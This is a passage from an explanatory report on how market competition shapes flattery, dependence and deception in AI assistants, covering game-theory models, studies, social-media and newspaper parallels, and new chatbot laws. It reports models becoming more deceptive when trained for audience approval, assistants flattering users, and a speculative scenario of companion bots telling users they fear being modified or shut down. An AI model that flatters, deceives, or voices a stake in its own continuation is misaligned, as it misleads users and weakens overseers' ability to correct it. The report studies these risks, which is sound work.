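| Flatters, at a cost of 12 alone but 6 if the rival does it too | 48 | 44 |
| Flatters at a cost of 5, and gains extra use worth 8 | 63 | 53 |

In the fourth row, a flattering assistant attracts less criticism when its rivals flatter too. Neither company then gains by switching alone, because switching to flattery when both are accurate lowers its payoff from 50 to 48, and switching to accuracy when both flatter lowers it from 44 to 40. Users could be stuck with flattery that neither company would have introduced on its own. This may be the closest of these games to today's market, given the earlier evidence that people are less satisfied with an assistant that flatters them less but gain little from one that flatters them more.

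In the last row, flattery also makes people use assistants more, which is worth 8 users to each company that flatters. If both flatter, each ends up with 53 users, more than the 50 each would have if both stayed accurate. They have no dilemma and no reason to want an agreement against flattery. Flattery harms users, who get worse advice, and other people affected by that advice. This is a *shared bias*, a departure from users' interests that all providers profit from, so users can't avoid it by switching providers.

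Real companies face this choice again with every update, which can discourage flattery when it would leave the companies worse off. In the original game, a company that starts flattering gains 5 in the first month. If its rival copies it in the second, both then get 45 a month instead of 50, and after three months the first company is worse off than if it had stayed accurate. A patient company might therefore hold back if it expects its rival to notice and respond. Rivals can notice fairly easily, since anyone can test a competitor's assistant. But it is harder for a company to be patient when it is losing money and needs to show investors growth.

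### How providers have responded to rivals

Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025 because he was worried about Google's Gemini 3. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. Altman's memo asked staff for better personalisation, faster and more reliable responses, and answers to a wider range of questions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025). Nick Turley said the aim was to make ChatGPT feel "more intuitive and personal", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

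Much of this was good for users, including the improvements to speed and reliability and the temporary delay of the company's advertising plans. Personalisation is more mixed, because it can also increase flattery and lock-in. Users' cool response to a safer ChatGPT had prompted the "Code Orange" two months earlier, which is closer to the game above.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in models' flattery since 2024, which suggests that companies are not competing by adding ever more of it. This doesn't rule out the game, which predicts that companies will settle on a level of flattery rather than keep raising it.

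Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants before each decision whether they would rather discuss it with the chatbot or save the conversation for a later decision. People wanted the chatbot more for complex decisions and those with a right answer, and less for moral ones. So providers may compete for many users on tasks where flattery is of little help. But this was a paid experiment, and people who turn to an assistant after a quarrel may want something else from it.

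### Arms races and the attention economy

An arms race is a contest in which each side's spending cancels out the other's. If two hostile countries each buy a hundred missiles, neither is stronger relative to the other, and both are poorer. The original game is similar: when both companies flatter, they keep the same users and damage their reputations. Like countries in an arms race, they would have a reason to negotiate a treaty. The comparison fails once flattery increases total use, because then both companies profit from the race, and it harms people who have no say in it.

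Social media is a closer parallel. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, argued at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019) hearing that companies that sell advertising compete for a limited supply of attention, and that this becomes a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". Companies began with simple devices, such as endless feeds. They then added followers and likes, which made people seek attention from one another, and later used algorithms to predict what would keep each person watching. Each time one company appealed to a deeper impulse, its rivals had a reason to follow.

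Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model this argument mathematically in *Addictive Platforms*. In their model, companies offer free services and earn more the longer users stay. Users first choose which services to join, then divide their time among them. A company can make its service more addictive, which lowers the benefit of joining but makes each additional minute more tempting.

Using one of the paper's example formulas, suppose a user has four hours a day for two apps. Each app can have a "hook", which is time she must spend before she gets any benefit. Only the time beyond the hook is useful to her, and each extra useful hour is worth less than the one before, so she divides her day to get the same useful time from both apps.

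| | Time on app A | Time on app B | Useful time on each app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither app has a hook | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Only A has a one-hour hook | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Both have a one-hour hook | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |

App A's hook takes half an hour a day from B. When B copies it, each app gets its original share of the user's time back, but she has lost half of her useful time. The hooks can't keep growing, because at about 1.4 hours each she would do better to drop one app. An app with no competitor would get all four hours anyway and would gain nothing from a hook, so in this case competition harms her.

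Competition makes services more addictive when her time is scarce, but less addictive when she has plenty of it. If she has plenty of time, a company with no competitor can use a strong hook to get more of it, as long as joining is still slightly better for her than not joining. If she already uses another app, she loses less by refusing to join, so a new company has to offer her something better. Ichihashi and Kim also find that if hooks cost money to develop, companies can end up with stronger hooks than are good even for the companies, as in the original game.

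This suggests that the effect of competition on an AI product depends on how scarce its users' attention is. Companion apps compete with games, television and one another for people's evenings, so their users' attention is scarce. Someone who asks an assistant to convert a recipe has a minute to spare and isn't choosing between competing uses of her time. The paper's model also assumes that users understand how addictive a service is before they join it. People who start by asking an assistant for help with emails and gradually come to confide in it often don't understand this beforehand.

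Companies that charge a fixed price instead of earning money from attention have no reason to add features that hook users. Under some conditions, however, users benefit more when companies compete for attention than when they compete on price. A monthly subscription comes close to a fixed price, but it can still reward dependence because subscribers can cancel.

### What carries over from social media

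Speakers on podcasts from Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, have applied the argument to chatbots. One described a race "for our affection and even our intimacy". On another episode, Zak Stein called the result the "attachment economy" and argued that the publicised cases of harm are part of a widespread problem, while AI companies present them as rare exceptions. The evidence on attachment described earlier supports the concern about incentives better than the claim that severe harm is widespread.

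AI companies, like online platforms before them, judge a product by what users do. Many people regret the time they spend on those platforms, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that bad incentives are only part of the explanation. People often choose things in the moment that they would not choose on reflection, so a company that wanted to make its users happy could still fail if it learned what they wanted from their behaviour. A company that trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings or return rates could fail in the same way, even if it had no competitors.

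The comparison with social media is weaker on expense. A social network pays almost nothing to show one more post, but an AI provider pays for the computing behind every answer. Competing for users' time would therefore be expensive unless the provider has idle chips or advertisers are paying.

Users also usually come to an assistant with a task, and unlike a social media feed, a task has an end. Someone who wants a letter to her landlord is finished when the letter is good enough. An assistant that kept her talking for another half hour would annoy her, and a rival could win her over by being quicker. But a conversation about how she feels about her landlord has no natural end, so the comparison with social media is stronger there.

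People stay on social networks partly because their friends are there, but they don't need their friends to use the same AI assistant. To keep users, AI providers therefore depend more on habit and on what the assistant remembers about them, and a provider with a damaged reputation can lose users faster. But a social network mostly chooses among posts that other people have written, while an AI provider trains the system that writes every sentence, so it can adjust tone, warmth and agreement much more precisely.

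### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to beat competitors. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini used written biographies to play twenty imaginary people, who commented on both versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In another form of training, the model also learned to predict the comments. Finally, the trained and untrained models competed on new material, and GPT-4o checked their output for false or harmful content.

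The table gives the results of the training that included comments. The last two columns cover misleading product claims in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other texts.

| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
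| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made the models more popular in all six cases and more deceptive in five. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another reported a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78.

The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic because they are relative increases. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Its misleading sales pitches rose about 40%, or roughly four more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results came from different forms of training. The model that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7% more deceptive.

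El and Zou repeated the work with a different imaginary audience, described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims rose again, by an average of 18%, and populist campaign language by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly less common. How much a model learns to deceive depends a good deal on who is judging it.

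The researchers also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained version of Llama and one from the trained version. People preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. So simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones in judging which description sounds better. But nobody in the experiment bought the watch case and found out that it wasn't silicone, so in terms of the two-company game, the reputation penalty was zero. El and Zou accept that real users could check claims and punish invented ones, which might reduce the deception.

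The experiment doesn't show a race either. Each model learned from choices between its own drafts and then competed with its untrained version, and no rival adapted, so the results are better evidence about what training for approval does than about how companies react to each other. They still suggest that a company could become slightly less honest just by trying to win, even after telling its model to be truthful. Some providers limit this kind of training by their customers. OpenAI's service for customising models rejected the researchers' election material, but they found no comparable limit on training for sales or social media engagement.

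### Where the race could lead

Some researchers have tried to predict the long-term effects of such competition. Their arguments are mostly reasoned speculation, and each depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluator METR, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasion is unusually easy to train for. A few minutes after a conversation, a company can ask people whether the AI changed their minds, but it may have to wait months to see whether an AI ran a business well. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues have since made a small model about 50% more persuasive with only 56,000 conversations.

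Barnes argues that companies that train on simple customer feedback will tend to produce assistants that tell people what they want to hear, even if no one sets out to manipulate people. On a contentious subject, an assistant would get the best ratings by giving strong arguments for the user's side and weak versions of the opposing ones. People would also trust it on questions they can't check, because it is reliable on everyday questions they can check, and they would let it filter their news. In Barnes's most pessimistic scenario, companies facing unwelcome regulation win sympathy through companion bots that tell users they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

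The argument assumes that people will spend a lot of time with AI, since brief contacts such as political canvassing seem to change few minds. It also assumes that persuasive AI arrives well before AI that can carry out plans over many months, which would bring larger dangers. Barnes gave a 30% chance that a highly trusted assistant would be possible at least a year before the long-term planning kind, and 15% for a much more persuasive AI, but called these numbers "very made-up". Barnes also doubted that many easy tricks remain, because humans evolved among people who tried to manipulate them, and noted that what someone says right after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later. Barnes thought the danger was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

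Barnes mainly worries about assistants that agree with whoever is using them. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), which Gooen labels "speculative fiction", describes a market in 2028 where each political camp has its own AI. Supporters of Donald Trump use one system, the far left another, and centrists a third. A few academics and hedge funds use the most accurate one, which is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to.

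People in the story test the systems by having them bet against each other, and the accurate one wins at first. The others then learn to agree with it about precise, near-term facts, but on everything else they develop worldviews that are very hard to test, or in which losing bets doesn't matter. Each camp also realises that persuading an undecided person is much easier than converting a committed one, so the camps race to win over the undecided. By the time almost nobody is left to persuade, people with money and power have handed many of their decisions to systems they will never leave.

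This resembles the theory of switching costs, in which companies compete hardest for customers who are not yet tied to any company. Gooen assumes that people choose an AI by political identity and that accuracy by itself attracts few of them. xAI's marketing of Grok as "non-woke" fits the first assumption, but the largest providers would probably lose users by taking a side. Gooen also assumes that developers can make AI systems do what they intend, so in his story, solving that technical problem is not enough to protect people's beliefs. The story's outcome depends heavily on how much of an advantage an honest AI would have, which he leaves open.

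The research organisation Forethought asks whether such a process would correct itself. People with good information are better at recognising good sources, which improves their information further, while people with bad information find it harder to see what is wrong with it. AI adds new feedback loops. Inaccurate text written by today's models becomes training material for later ones, and early assistants shape what people expect from an assistant, and so what they will pay for. In the two-company game, the number of users who prefer flattery is fixed at 10, but if Forethought is right, years of flattering assistants could increase it.

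Two things have historically slowed such loops. Distorting what people believe takes many willing helpers, and the public eventually learns to distrust new forms of deception. Forethought argues that AI could do the helpers' work cheaply and change faster than people can adapt. This argument depends on the loops being strong and the corrections coming too late. Things need not go badly, though, because the same loops could also reinforce good tools, such as software that traces a claim back to its source, and a source that anyone can trace is hard to fake.

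Some early evidence supports one of these loops. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back more firmly and then learn from the result, until the range of views narrows in both. It reports signs that ChatGPT conversations were becoming less diverse, and tests the idea with simulations and a mathematical model. The conversations alone can't show that the loop was responsible, because ChatGPT's users and their reasons for using it were changing at the same time.

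These concerns have also spread beyond people who write scenarios. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could weaken societies' ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The paper's thirty authors include Hackenburg, Kirk, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran several of the experiments described earlier.

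## When competition rewards accuracy

In the two-company game, competition spreads flattery because flattery wins users. The same pressure would spread accuracy if users left assistants that misled them. Users may not even need an honest company, though defenders of markets usually argue that buyers will find one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealised market, a user can do nearly as well with several competing assistants that are biased in different directions as with a perfectly honest one.

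### Biases that cancel out

Their main example is a doctor who asks two AI assistants, each sponsored by a different drug company, how to treat patients. Both providers want the patient to recover, but each also earns more when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Drug A would do this patient more good than drug B, and each provider values a sale of its own sponsor's drug at an extra 0.4.

| Treatment (invented figures) | Benefit to the patient | Value to A's provider | Value to B's provider | Average of the two providers |
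|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

B's provider would rather the doctor chose the worse drug. But for each drug, the average of the two providers' values is 0.2 above the patient's benefit. Because the bonuses raise both averages by the same amount, the drug with the higher average is still the better one for the patient.

The general condition is

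−ε ≤ (*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*) − *u* ≤ ε

Here *u* is what the user gains from an action, each *U* is what one provider gains from it, the weights *w* are zero or more and add up to 1, and *c* is a constant. The condition requires some weighted average of the providers' goals to match the user's goal, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. It has to hold for everything the user might do and every way the world might turn out. In the example, each weight is a half, *c* is −0.2 and ε is zero. The proof only needs suitable weights to exist, so nobody has to know them or calculate the average.

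If the condition holds, then in every equilibrium the user ends up within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. An equilibrium is a situation in which no provider could gain by changing its assistant while the others keep theirs the same.

The proof is easiest to follow when the user tests all the assistants and then picks the best one. Suppose both assistants recommend drug B. A's provider could offer an honest assistant instead. The doctor would choose it, and the provider would get 0.9 instead of 0.3, so the situation cannot last. In general, if the doctor were doing badly, any provider could win her over with an honest assistant. If no provider wants to do this, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the honest one, and the same holds for any weighted average of their goals. One such average is the doctor's own goal, up to the error ε, so she can't be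 doing badly. The error enters once for each of the two outcomes, which gives the 2ε.

### When every provider has the same bias

Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the providers share. This is an inference from the condition, not a result in the paper.

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister. Phoning her sister tonight would be worth 0.6 to her, and talking to an assistant for another hour would be worth 0.5. If every provider shares her values but gains an extra 0.3 when she spends that hour with an assistant, each values the call at 0.6 and the conversation at 0.8. Any weighted average of the providers' values is therefore also higher for the conversation. Every assistant can encourage her to keep talking, and no provider would gain by suggesting the call. Adding a hundred more providers with the same interest wouldn't change this.

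This example assumes that every provider benefits from an hour the user spends with any assistant. Every provider may benefit in a similar way when the public relies more on AI in general, but a provider usually earns money only from its own users. The paper's model doesn't cover this, because its providers care what the user does and not whose assistant she uses, just as a drug company profits from a prescription no matter who suggested it. A provider that earns only from its own users would rather have the woman spend ten useful minutes with its assistant than an hour with a rival's. It could win her by telling her to phone her sister, but only if she could recognize that as the better advice.

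The biases of different business models can also offset each other. In the earlier example of Maria, doubling her messages cost the subscription provider $6 a month and earned the ad-funded provider an extra $3. If the subscription provider has a weight of one-third and the ad-funded one two-thirds, the average effect of the extra messages on profit is zero. A market with both kinds of provider is therefore less biased towards heavy use than one funded only by ads. But both providers would still have an incentive to make it painful for Maria to stop, since one would get more renewals and the other would show her more ads.

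Flattery also seems to be a shared bias. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning, so a user could not have offset one model's flattery by consulting another of them.

### What users and providers have to do

The guarantee assumes that the user knows how each assistant behaves, chooses the one that serves her best on average, asks it the right questions and draws the right conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is highly stylised. In one version of the result they relax these assumptions, so that the user only reports what she currently believes and is more likely, but not certain, to pick the better option. She still does nearly as well as possible, though this version needs further assumptions about how her information relates to the assistant's.

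There is some evidence that people choose sensibly when to consult an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants tended to ask for the chatbot on the tasks where they later found it more useful. Those who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their first leaning after a chat than those who used it less often. So frequent use doesn't seem to make people easier to flatter, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

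Providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge will convict unless she learns something new, so a prosecutor who ignores the defence has no reason to reveal anything. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor does best by calling all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones innocent. Half the defendants the lawyer calls innocent are then guilty, and this judge acquits when the odds are even. She gets a third of the cases wrong, the same as if she convicted everyone. A prosecutor who noticed what the defence was doing would reveal the evidence against the guilty, and the judge would then decide every case correctly.

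The paper tests the averaging condition with simulations. The researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 short moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's values. They then created 100 slightly different assistants by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of these assistants had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single one. When they repeated the test with real viewers' film ratings, the reduction was more than 70%. An equally weighted average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single assistant. On real opinion surveys, weighted combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers better than any one model did.

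These tests support the condition when assistants' errors are scattered in different directions, as one would expect when the assistants differ only in wording or personality. None of the simulated assistants had a commercial interest, so the tests can't show whether real providers' interests cancel out.

The researchers also calculated the equilibria of small markets with up to six assistants. The user never did worse than the theory predicted, and usually did better. In most cases, much of the gain came from adding a second assistant.

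The original model has one user, who stands in for everyone. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users who want different things. If providers can tailor their assistants to each person, and a similar averaging condition holds, every user benefits nearly as much as they would from an aligned assistant. If each provider has to offer everyone the same assistant, the guarantee can fail completely. In one of the paper's examples, the assistants tell users almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to stop some people from acting in ways it dislikes.

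Memory can lead to the flattery and lock-in described earlier, but it also has the advantage of letting providers compete for each user separately. This competition helps a user only if she can compare assistants and switch to the better one. If switching is too hard, her provider loses little by serving her badly. She also needs the assistant to stay roughly as it was when she chose it, but providers update their assistants many times a year.

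### What economists learned from newspapers

Newspapers have long sold information that readers cannot easily check. In *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (2008), Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that competition usually reduces bias that comes from owners or governments, but may not reduce bias that readers want.

Suppose a newspaper would make $3 million by being the only one to print a damaging story, and the government would pay up to $10 million to bury it. The government would have to offer each newspaper at least $3 million, which comes to $6 million for two newspapers but $12 million for four, more than it is willing to pay. Something similar happened in 1971, when a court stopped The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The man who had leaked them offered them to three television networks, which refused, and then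 to The Washington Post, which printed them.

Having many AI providers should likewise make it expensive for a government to bribe them all to stay silent. But Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a government can deter any number of companies by threatening a severe enough punishment, which it never has to carry out if they all obey. Chinese AI companies are closer to this situation because they need a licence to operate.

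Competition also makes failures easier to see. If a town's only newspaper misses a scandal, its readers never find out about it. If a rival prints the story, they learn what their newspaper missed and may trust it less. People can also lose their jobs when failures are exposed. Two top editors of The New York Times resigned in the scandal over a reporter's fraudulent stories. CBS News forced out three senior staff after it based a report about George W. Bush's military service on fraudulent documents.

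Some economists are less optimistic about competition, even when bias begins in the newsroom. Baron's *Persistent Media Bias* models news organisations that tolerate biased journalists because this raises profits. In the model, sceptical readers pay less for biased news, but rivals don't drive it out of the market, and bias can be greater with competition than without it.

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model readers who want to see their beliefs confirmed but also dislike slanted reporting. Suppose the true figure for some economic change is 0, every reader believes it is 10, and readers dislike slant and contradiction equally. A newspaper with no rivals would report 5. If a second one opened, both would still report 5, and competition would only lower the price.

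If readers' beliefs are instead spread evenly from −10 to 10, a single newspaper serving all of them would report 0, which is the truth. Two newspapers would report −7.5 and 7.5, so competition makes each one less accurate. Each slants towards a belief more extreme than any reader holds, because newspapers that are further apart compete less on price. But a reader who buys both can work out the truth, because each prints the facts that the other omits.

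Political slant in AI assistants can resemble this divided market. Someone who asked Grok and GPT-6.1 Sol about the same races in the Convovo study would usually have got a Republican from one and a Democrat from the other, and could have noticed the difference.

Flattery is more like the market where everyone shares a belief, because most people like to hear that they are right. Users disagree with each other, but each assistant slants its answers towards whoever is asking, so someone who consults a second assistant will probably get another answer slanted the same way, perhaps at a lower price.

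Gentzkow and Shapiro think competition might still help, depending on why people prefer sources that agree with them. If people knowingly choose comfort over accuracy, they won't care when a rival exposes the slant. If they sincerely think the agreeable source is more accurate, exposing its slant can make them trust it less. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called a flattering chatbot "objective" seem to be in the second group.

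Users could still be hard to persuade. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that someone who is sure Elvis Presley is dead has good reason to distrust a newspaper that reports he is alive. A man who is equally sure that his wife is to blame for their arguments will distrust an assistant that blames him, and he will think he is being careful.

### Where buyers check the work

The best evidence that customers will pay for accuracy comes from businesses, especially in software, where a program that fails its tests is plainly wrong. Business spending on AI coding tools reached $34 billion in 2026, and two companies received 70% of it (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*).

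Large companies also compare providers directly. In a survey of 100 of their chief information officers, 81% said they used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the respondents attributed the growth in adoption to rapid improvements in the models' capabilities. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that ran the survey, has invested in OpenAI.

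Trying a product doesn't commit a company to relying on it. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that 52 of the 75 companies that had OpenAI's platform for building agents had made it their main one, compared with only 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. The figures don't show why, but they suggest that many companies use several products before choosing a main one.

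Even businesses do not always want the most capable model, because buyers reward accuracy only up to the level a task requires. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 46% of OpenAI's customers used its latest models, and many companies kept older ones that did the job well enough.

It is harder to show that customers punish failure. In spring 2026, users complained loudly about outages and declining quality at Anthropic, and The Decoder reported that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, listed this among the threats to the company's lead. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by August, Ramp's data showed OpenAI recovering among American companies. But the share of companies paying Anthropic still rose by about nine percentage points between April and September, a slightly larger rise than OpenAI's. Among companies that used both, Anthropic's share of the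 spending fell sharply over the year. That could be because dissatisfied customers kept their accounts but moved their work, or because customers wanted lower prices, since OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper for similar tasks.

Buyers who can't run their own trials can compare models on public benchmarks, which are shared tests. A benchmark rewards accuracy only if its scoring depends on correct answers. Tests with known answers don't reward agreeableness, but Chatbot Arena can, because it ranks models by the public's votes.

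### How far this reaches into personal advice

Business customers' demand for accuracy could also benefit people who ask for personal advice, because a provider can use the same underlying model for both. But a model that writes good code can still give poor advice about a marriage. In Anthropic's own study, Claude's conversations about relationships were far riskier for users than those about software. A provider can also give the two groups different versions, as xAI did when it left its political instructions out of the version of Grok it sold to businesses.

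Reputation does discourage extreme failures. OpenAI began withdrawing its most flattering version of GPT-4o within days, because anyone could see that the model was praising bad ideas, such as a soggy cereal cafe. Milder flattery is much harder to expose. If two assistants disagree about a tax rule, the user can look it up, but if they disagree about whether she owes her sister an apology, she has no similar way to check and may well prefer the one that sided with her.

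Users who notice the flattery don't necessarily switch to a better assistant. Some of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues stopped using AI for emotional matters but kept it for practical tasks. If they stay with the same provider, it loses some conversations but keeps their subscriptions, and no rival gains by being more candid. The people who still ask the assistant for personal advice are then more likely to be those who enjoy the flattery or haven't noticed it. If the provider trains on their reactions, it will learn that people like the advice as it is.

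In the newspaper model, reading two newspapers works because they slant in opposite directions. A flattering assistant slants towards whoever is asking, so a user who has quarrelled with her sister could describe the quarrel once as herself and once as her sister, and compare the answers. She would have to present her sister's side fairly and turn off the assistant's memory, which might otherwise reveal which sister she is.

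## Laws and company rules that change the incentives

Few users will describe every quarrel from both sides to check whether an assistant is flattering them. Lawmakers, courts and providers can reduce the need for such checks by making flattery and dependence less profitable.

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than the behaviour earns. In the version of the two-company game where flattery also increases use, each company gained the equivalent of 13 users by flattering, whatever its rival did. If a regulator catches flattery with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*, flattery stops paying when

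*p* × *F* > 13

Suppose two competing companies each start with 50 users. If a regulator catches every case of flattery, it needs a fine worth just over 13 users to deter it. If it catches only a quarter of cases, the fine must be worth more than 52 users, which is more than a company started with. Flattery is hard to detect, so a law against it may achieve little without good tests.

### Limits on advertising

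The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Ed Markey of Massachusetts, would stop providers from advertising to users they know are under 18. It would also bar chatbots from recommending a product to these users if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation. This second rule would cover paid bias within an answer, which a ban on labelled ads would miss. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce both rules.

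The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, 2026, and it still needs to pass the full Senate and the House. The committee removed the provision that would have let individuals sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill would also have little effect on the business it targets, because OpenAI launched its ads for adults only.

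California has passed a milder rule as part of Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. From July 2027, chatbots may show children labelled ads based on an interest in goods or services they expressed in the current session, but may not target them using other personal details from the chat. A provider could show a shoe ad to a 15-year-old who asks about running shoes, but could not choose an ad because she said she felt ugly.

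Utah's law on mental health chatbots restricts advertising in the chat and the use of chat logs for advertising, according to the table in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). None of these measures limits how many ads an ordinary assistant can show adults, the kind of cap studied in the advertising model described earlier.

### Rules on how chatbots behave

The first American laws on companion chatbots mostly required warnings. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires providers to tell users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are talking to an AI, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Providers must also respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. OpenAI brings in that much revenue in a little over an hour.

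An early draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) would have required reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no such rule.

Both states went much further in 2026. The table compares their new rules for users under 18, based on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

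| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against praise or flattery that is excessive for the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Attachment | Reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance, discouraging breaks or claiming a special relationship | No claims to have feelings, personal opinions or a relationship with the user |
| Memory | Off by default, with some exceptions for users of 16 and 17 | No use of personal or health details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
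| Time | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | No limit |
| Enforcement | Public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional; harmed children can also sue | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |
| Start of these rules | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Both laws can apply to general assistants as well as companion apps. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. New York's definition covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

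California's penalties grow with the number of children affected. If a provider negligently broke one rule for 100,000 children, it could owe up to $500 million. But a prosecutor would have to show that the provider's measures were unreasonable, which is harder than finding one bad reply.

New York's rule is stricter and vaguer than California's. If a 16-year-old shows an assistant her short story and it calls the opening vivid, the provider could argue under California's rule that the praise fits the story. New York bans flattery without defining it, so a cautious provider might make its assistant cold towards teenagers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, said the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior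 with kids*.

California's change also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. The new law removes the old law's duties towards known minors, such as reminding them to take a break every three hours. Californian laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the replacement duties start six months later.

Congress is also considering design rules. Markey's bill would ban badges and rewards for time spent, push notifications, and messages that solicit engagement from a minor. The ban could cover the most effective reply to a goodbye in De Freitas's experiments, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. The bill would also limit memory to a session, which ends 12 hours after the last message or three days after the session began. Parents could extend the limit to 30 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) instead describes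 30 days as the default.

The stricter GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), but it still needed a full Senate vote.

The European Union's AI Act also protects adults. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban probably doesn't cover an assistant that tells a man his restaurant plan is exciting, even if it does the same to millions of people.

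In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate a human personality. The draft prohibited providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It addresses attachment more directly than Europe's law does. But a provider rarely needs to make dependence a goal, because dependence can result from choosing whichever version of the service keeps more users.

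The FTC opened a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, it asked companies about safety tests, age limits and the use of personal data. It also asked how they make money from engagement. The agency can compel companies to answer, and their answers could reveal which measures they optimise for, but the study doesn't impose any rules.

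### Rules on leaving a provider

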